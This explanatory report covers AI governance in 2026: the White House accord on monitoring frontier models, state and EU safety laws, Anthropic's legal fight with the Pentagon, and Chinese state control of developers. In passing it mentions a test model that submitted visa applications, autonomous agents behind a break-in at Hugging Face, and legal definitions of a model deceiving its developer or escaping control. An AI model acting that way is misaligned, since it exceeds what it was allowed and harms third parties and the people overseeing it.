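Reports also differ on who signed. Trump spoke of a large group of company leaders, and the guests at the lunch included Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos. The signature page that Trump posted that night shows who did. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six signatories besides Trump: four chief executives (Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg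 drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) confirms that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The companies largely wrote their own commitments. Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. He circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang and some officials helped shape the text.

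webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently.
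4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Under this design, the reports go no further than the company's own board, and none of the four layers involves sending an audit to the government or the public. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

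The accord sets no deadline and no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies "have to self-police". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of these things. The outside audit is probably the most valuable part, because an auditor could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or would rather not report. But each company picks its own auditor, and nobody has said how much the auditor must be allowed to see.

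A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it could target a company that publicly claims to have independent audits when it has none. However, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission.

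On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". The decision counts in favour of self-policing, though OpenAI could have continued the rollout without breaking any federal rule.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump had said that about ten people would watch over the accord. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Counted from that date, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

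Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The president's science advisers will report on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models.

The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They did not say what would happen to a company that reported late, and no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

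An early-warning system would fill a gap, because federal officials otherwise learn of an incident only when a developer chooses to tell them. But without a penalty for failing to report, developers have especially little reason to disclose embarrassing incidents. An intelligence chief and a defence official will lead the system and collect the reports, so developers will answer mainly to the national security side of government, and Congress and the public may see very little of what developers disclose.

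### The binding duties

Three laws set duties that a public authority can enforce. None of them requires a government to approve a model before launch.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents to the state | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
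| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Document the model; for the most powerful models, also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the EU market |
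| Federal review and the September accord | Voluntary | Early access for officials; internal and external audits | Nobody | None |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from using models internally, risks that the federal framework seems not to cover.

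Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and so does a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. A hack that hurts nobody could fall outside both. The threshold of 10^26 operations can also miss very strong models, because a developer with efficient methods can train one with fewer.

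New York's law is similar to California's, but it has a shorter deadline for reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

The federal government wants states to regulate AI less. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Duball, Congress has also tried to override such laws but has not reached agreement. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a judge sets it aside.

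Fines of $1 million are small for companies that spend billions on computing, so lawsuits over actual harm may matter more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. An earlier private class action in San Francisco relies on California's computer fraud law. Duball reports that the plaintiffs argue OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that the agents acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering.

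Neither case has produced a ruling on what developers must do. Lawsuits work only after something has gone wrong, but they can force a company to hand over internal documents and explain its decisions under oath, which no federal reviewer can currently do.

The European rules are the strongest of the three. They apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission. The AI Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, access to the model for its own tests. Since August it has also been able to order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A company with yearly revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

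Most leading American developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply with the law. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The law still applies to companies that don't sign.

The AI Act leaves national security to the member states. It excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The Act therefore covers a system sold to both the French army and hospitals, but not one built only for the army. The exclusion limits what the AI Office can learn about the most sensitive uses of a model, but a developer that sells to a defence ministry must still follow the rules for its commercial products.

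## How far do American developers depend on the military, and what happens when one refuses?

The leading American developers get very little of their revenue from military contracts, but a developer that refuses the military's terms can lose far more than its contract is worth. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge has since struck down the broadest of these measures, but the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude survived a separate appeal and remains in force.

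### What the developers sell

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though it may pay much less. The bigger change since then is that these models have spread to classified networks, which the military uses to plan operations and handle intelligence. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on those networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified use with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft and several other companies, but not Anthropic.

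| Developer | Known defence work | Classified networks | Published limits on military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Contract worth up to $200 million; a second agreement in February 2026 | Yes | No mass domestic surveillance; no autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Anthropic | Contract worth up to $200 million over two years | Yes, until the Pentagon excluded it | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare |
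| Google | Contract worth up to $200 million; a share of a $9 billion cloud contract | Yes | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Contract worth up to $200 million; SpaceX also has about $5.9 billion in military launches | Yes | None known beyond the law |
| Meta | No large contract for models; lets defence agencies use its open-weight Llama models | Possible, since an agency can run the weights itself | Llama's licence bans military use, but Meta exempts the US government and some allies |
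| Microsoft | A share of the same $9 billion cloud contract; hosts OpenAI's models for the government | Yes | No mass surveillance of civilians |

Google and Microsoft share the cloud contract with Amazon and Oracle, and it pays mostly for ordinary computing.

For most of these companies, military contracts are a small share of revenue. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7 percent of its reported annualized revenue of $14 billion at the time. For Google's parent company, the full $200 million is about 0.05 percent of one year's revenue. For OpenAI, which had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, the same ceiling is about 1.5 percent. The values of the newer classified agreements are not public, but they would have to be many times larger to matter much financially. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the exception. Its launch contract alone is worth about thirty times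 xAI's AI contract, which gives it a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with the Pentagon.

Developers could lose more business from their other customers than from the military itself. Many large companies that buy AI also sell to the military, and they will drop a supplier that puts their military contracts at risk. Anthropic told a court that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Anthropic was arguing its own case, but even $2 billion would be twenty times the yearly value of its Pentagon contract.

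### The demand for "any lawful use"

The fullest public record of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in San Francisco, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). According to the ruling, the relationship had been going well. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

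Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking. The terms always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", but Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

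Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can legally buy records of people's movements and browsing from data brokers. No agency has enough analysts to study such records for every American, but a model could. Anthropic also said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. As models improve, the objection about reliability could disappear, while the objection about surveillance gets stronger.

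The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If accurate, this is the strongest fact on the government's side, because commanders would not want to have to call a supplier during an attack.

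Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, based on media reports in the court record, as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

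On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

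### The ban and OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 that Friday afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

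Taken literally, that sentence would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude in its accounts department, and Amazon, a military supplier, from renting computers to Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But by then more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the association.

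Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. It allowed its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism, it added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. OpenAI says the laws and policies in force when it signed will still apply even if the government later loosens them.

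The main difference is that OpenAI tied its limit on weapons to existing rules, while Anthropic wanted a ban that applied whatever the rules said. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, which may be too harsh, since OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, with safety software it controls and its own security-cleared staff involved. If the agreement works as described, OpenAI has more technical control over the military's use of its models than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. This makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon acted against Anthropic mainly because it feared a supplier might interfere.

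Talks with Anthropic also continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws that each let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems without the usual procedure for barring a contractor.

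| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act of 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add harmful functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | The same acts, or extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
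| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, and a supplier has 60 days to file one, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The older law has no such rule. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in its home city, San Francisco, where it could also challenge the presidential ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

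The early rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March Lin issued an injunction that suspended the ban, the order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, which was made under a different law, so it stayed in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. It agreed to hear the case quickly.

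### Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk?

In August Lin made her injunction permanent and set aside the section 3252 designation. She held that the statute is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not such an act.

The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. Michael had warned in March that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the weights of the military's copy do not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot reach them. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new version, and that any software supplier could attempt the same thing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands.

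The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Its files contain no discussion of milder measures, such as ending the contract. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

On 3 September the Pentagon said that the supply-chain label was still in effect. This was correct, because Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law.

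Three weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to cover any skilful control. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training and the military cannot use the same version forever, the majority saw a risk that a later version would refuse a lawful order. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant hostile and deceptive acts.

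The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two statutes. But the majority's own reading has a serious problem, because every developer shapes its model through training and every new version might refuse something. If that is enough to make a supplier a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon can apply the label to any AI supplier whose terms it dislikes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint. Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better.

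The majority argued more convincingly that the Pentagon can stop buying Claude at any time, but that this does not remove Claude from the products its contractors supply. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than check every use by every contractor. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with subcontractors too, and the Pentagon's files contain no explanation of why it considered those rules inadequate.

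### Was it a punishment for speaking out?

The two courts do conflict over the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions, even if the company is a contractor. Lin found that the government had done this, and the D.C. Circuit found that it had not.

Lin relied partly on the posts of 27 February, in which Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and Hegseth mocked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo was more damaging because it cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had become unacceptable. The D.C. Circuit replied that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and would have accepted a company with the same opinions if it had signed.

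The timing partly supports the appeals court. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, before Amodei's public refusal, and offered to drop it if Anthropic accepted the term. But the press had been covering the dispute for weeks by then. The government also told Lin that it would have worried about tampering "regardless of DoW's contractual rights" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon). If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, so the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation.

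The Pentagon would probably have stopped using Claude even if Anthropic had stayed silent. The government's other actions are much harder to explain unless it wanted to punish the company. A disagreement over military contracts gives the housing finance agency no reason to stop using Claude, and it does not justify telling contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

### Who should set the terms?

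The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military and Congress can cut off the money, but nobody elected Amodei. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are vague, and if the supplier has a say in what they mean, officers can't know in advance which lawful orders they will be able to carry out. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology cannot reserve control over lawful military uses. The worry about supplier control has some basis, because in 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

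Anthropic's best argument is that sellers set terms all the time, and customers who dislike them can go elsewhere. The company stated its limits openly, the Pentagon worked under them for about two years, and other suppliers were available. The democratic argument is also weaker where Congress has not considered a new technology. For domestic surveillance, "any lawful use" in practice means any use the executive's own lawyers approve, often in secret.

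These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The first shows that the Pentagon should be free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, which Lin's order allows and Anthropic never disputed. It does not show that the government may damage the company's other business. The hard case would be a model that the military needed and could not replace. That was a real possibility in February because Claude was so well established on classified networks, but by May the Pentagon had several alternatives.

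### The position in December

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that it had no chance to respond before the designation, although courts have given that chance even to alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The panel had called any such error harmless, because Hegseth considered the company's objections afterwards and rejected them in June.

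The full D.C. Circuit has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026) thinks it will probably take this case too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by late November. The government was also expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, and either case could reach the Supreme Court.

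For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while civilian agencies can use it. Even the Pentagon has been inconsistent. Lin cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a month after the designation.

Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or could be designated a supply chain risk too. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* reports that Michael said in May that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single model. The Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified networks, so a developer that objects to a use can withhold its own model from it but probably cannot stop the military from using another company's.

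## How does the Chinese state direct its AI developers?

The Chinese state reviews public AI services before they launch, and in 2026 it tightened its control over the people, money and technology that leave the country. In April officials ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had already moved to Singapore. Most leading Chinese developers are still private companies that compete hard with one another, and officials have softened rules after companies objected in private. A Chinese company that fought an order in public, as Anthropic fought the Pentagon, would have very little chance of winning.

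### The duty to assist

The broadest power comes from the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Anyone who obstructs them faces up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law does not define the help, so an agency could ask a developer for users' conversations, a copy of an unreleased model or its engineers' time.

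Tanner, a specialist on Chinese security policy, called these duties "ill-defined and open-ended" in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). But the law also says that agencies must respect human rights and stay within their powers, and that companies must help only "in accordance with the law". That phrase could mean that the law creates no new duties and only repeats those in other statutes.

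Even on that reading, the other statutes require companies to help with state investigations. The Data Security Law of 2021 obliges them to hand over data that the police or state security need for a national security or criminal investigation, and the Cybersecurity Law adds a duty of technical support. Under the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), internet companies must give "necessary support and assistance" to espionage investigations. CNA, an American research organisation, writes in *China national security laws implications beyond borders* that these laws can also be used to justify demanding encryption keys from foreign companies in China.

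Section 702 imposes a similar duty on American companies, but a company can challenge a demand before the court that oversees the programme. The Chinese intelligence law gives people a right to complain about abuses to "the relevant authorities" but doesn't mention a court. There is no well-documented case of an agency using these laws against an AI developer, but such a case would probably be secret.

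### How a chatbot gets to the public

The rules for AI services are more specific and much better documented. Seven agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA, a database of AI laws, publishes in translation. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. A developer can train a model and use it internally without filing anything, so the government review covers only the launch of a service.

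Suppose a company in Chengdu has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot.

1. It works out which procedure applies. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing, and a general chatbot nearly always counts. If the company had built an app on someone else's approved model, it would need only a simpler local registration, as AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains.
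2. It tests the chatbot against a national standard that took effect in November 2025, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, lists the materials: at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should not.
3. It talks informally to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. No rule requires this, but Tech Jacks Solutions says that every company does it.
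4. It files twice. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that the algorithm goes to the CAC's central office and the AI service to the provincial one.
5. Once officials accept the filing, it launches the chatbot and displays the filing details to users.

The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document that set the pass marks. At least 90 percent of sampled answers had to be acceptable. The chatbot also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of the permitted ones. Without the 5 percent limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything remotely political.

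The measures require "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. After launch, a company that finds illegal content must remove it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report it to the authorities. The company must also report users who break the law. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses to fix a serious problem.

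Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics* contrasts two views: Angela Zhang points out that many companies now only have to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that officials used registration like a licence by withholding acceptance. Sheehan's description fits new chatbots better, because a company cannot safely launch one until officials accept its filing.

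But officials accept many filings. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 filed services by the end of 2025. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* puts the total at 988 by 30 June 2026, an increase of about 40 services a month. These figures cover only successful filings, and it is unknown how many companies gave up or changed their model during the informal talks.

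### New controls in 2026

The filing system governs what developers offer within China, while the newer controls cover what might leave the country. The evidence for these newer controls varies widely.

| Control | When | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approval for leading AI staff | Early 2026 | Official consent before a trip abroad | Unnamed sources |
| Consent for American investment | April 2026 | Official approval before some developers take American money | Unnamed sources for the named companies |
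| Order against Meta's purchase of Manus | 27 April 2026 | Both sides must undo the deal | Public order of one line |
| Outbound investment rules | 1 July 2026 | Chinese investors must follow new rules when they invest abroad | Published rules |
| Exit bans to protect technology | 15 September 2026 | People whom officials consider a risk can be kept in China | Published rules |
| Registration of AI technology exports | 16 October 2026 | Companies must register before they transfer listed technology | Published announcement |

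### Travel

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval before they go abroad. Officials choose who needs approval based on strategic value rather than seniority, according to Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms*, so a young researcher might need it while their manager does not. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that some staff have had to hand their passports to their employers.

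The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reports that by late September the controls had been extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for a short holiday. It is unclear how many families this affects.

All four outlets rely on Bloomberg's reporting, which relies on unnamed sources, so their agreement adds little evidence. Still, the reports are plausible. China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) also reports that the published rules of 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

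The US government has no comparable power over an ordinary engineer. An American at OpenAI who has no security clearance can go to Paris without asking anyone. Travel controls are also hard for a company to avoid, since it can rent computers in another country much more easily than it can replace its best researchers. But the controls may backfire, because a talented student who expects to lose their passport later has a good reason to leave China before that happens.

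### Manus and foreign money

Manus makes an AI agent that uses other companies' models to carry out tasks. Its founders are Chinese and built much of the technology in China. In 2025 they moved its headquarters to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion.

Chinese officials opened a review the next month. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, published a one-line statement that prohibited foreign investment in Manus "in accordance with laws and regulations" and told the parties to withdraw (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). By June Meta had barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026).

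The legal basis for the ban was a 2021 regulation on foreign investment, under which officials review purchases that would give a foreign investor control of a sensitive Chinese business. A review can take up to 105 working days, or longer in special cases. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks this was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

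The order gave no reasons, but Zhou infers that the most likely ones were that Meta would have obtained Chinese technology and data, and that the move to Singapore looked like an attempt to avoid Chinese controls. Zhou concludes that officials look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from and pay little attention to where it is headquartered. There may also have been a diplomatic motive, as Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) notes that the order came weeks before a high-profile summit.

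China had no direct authority over Meta, an American company, or Manus, a Singaporean one, but it could pressure both in other ways. Meta's services are blocked in China, yet it earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based there, nine times the price of Manus. The founders probably also had family and former colleagues in China. Neither company seems to have seriously tested whether it could ignore the order.

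Officials also became stricter about foreign money in companies that stay in China. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the NDRC said in April it would examine foreign investment in AI companies, particularly American investment, much more closely. Press reports that month, citing unnamed sources, named Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance as companies that need official consent before accepting American investment.

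Founders who want to follow Manus abroad must also deal with the outbound investment rules of 1 July, because moving a business usually means setting up and funding a foreign company. These rules let officials object before a company leaves, whereas officials acted on Manus only after it had left and found a buyer.

### The export list

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted exports. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) left the list open for comment until 15 November. It also introduced a temporary requirement, effective immediately, that companies register before they sell, license or otherwise transfer a listed technology to a foreigner. The requirement also applies when a foreigner takes control of the Chinese company that owns the technology, so a company in Manus's position would have to register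 before a sale.

*China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) explains that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents built for defence. Other models with at least 2 trillion weights could need a licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are that large.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises further details from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. A model could also be restricted if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, the same threshold as California's, or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. No Chinese model is in the top ten on Artificial Analysis's current index, so for now the limits on size and compute would matter more.

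According to that account, selling access to a restricted model through an app or a programming interface would not count as an export under the Chinese draft. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered such access. The Chinese draft is narrower on this point, probably because Beijing wants its developers to win foreign customers. Developers could publish weights with automatic permission but would still have to report the release. DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly already completed the process, though neither company immediately confirmed this.

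### Public money

Public money reaches Chinese developers through investment and cheaper computing. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That March, funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua, a state university. Shanghai, Shenzhen and other cities give companies vouchers that pay part of their computing bills. Some provinces have cut electricity prices by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, which also compensates for those chips' higher power use.

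DeepSeek depended much less on the state. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its early work with profits from a hedge fund. In October 2026 DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, both private companies. That is nearly twice as much as the national AI fund holds, so private investors can pay for a frontier developer if the state allows them to.

The Chinese state can gain influence over a company through even a small shareholding. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Chinese company law also requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations among their staff. These organisations have no formal power over a model, but they give the party a regular channel to managers.

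### Links to the military

The Chinese armed forces use commercial models, but it is often unclear whether the developers sell to them. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a dozen military procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Because both companies publish weights, a military contractor can download a model and adapt it without telling the developer. The notices are therefore evidence of military demand, but little evidence that DeepSeek consented to the use.

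The US government says some developers help the Chinese military directly. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek supports China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official did not publish the evidence, and DeepSeek did not respond. That November, the Financial Times described a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets. Alibaba called the accusation "complete nonsense".

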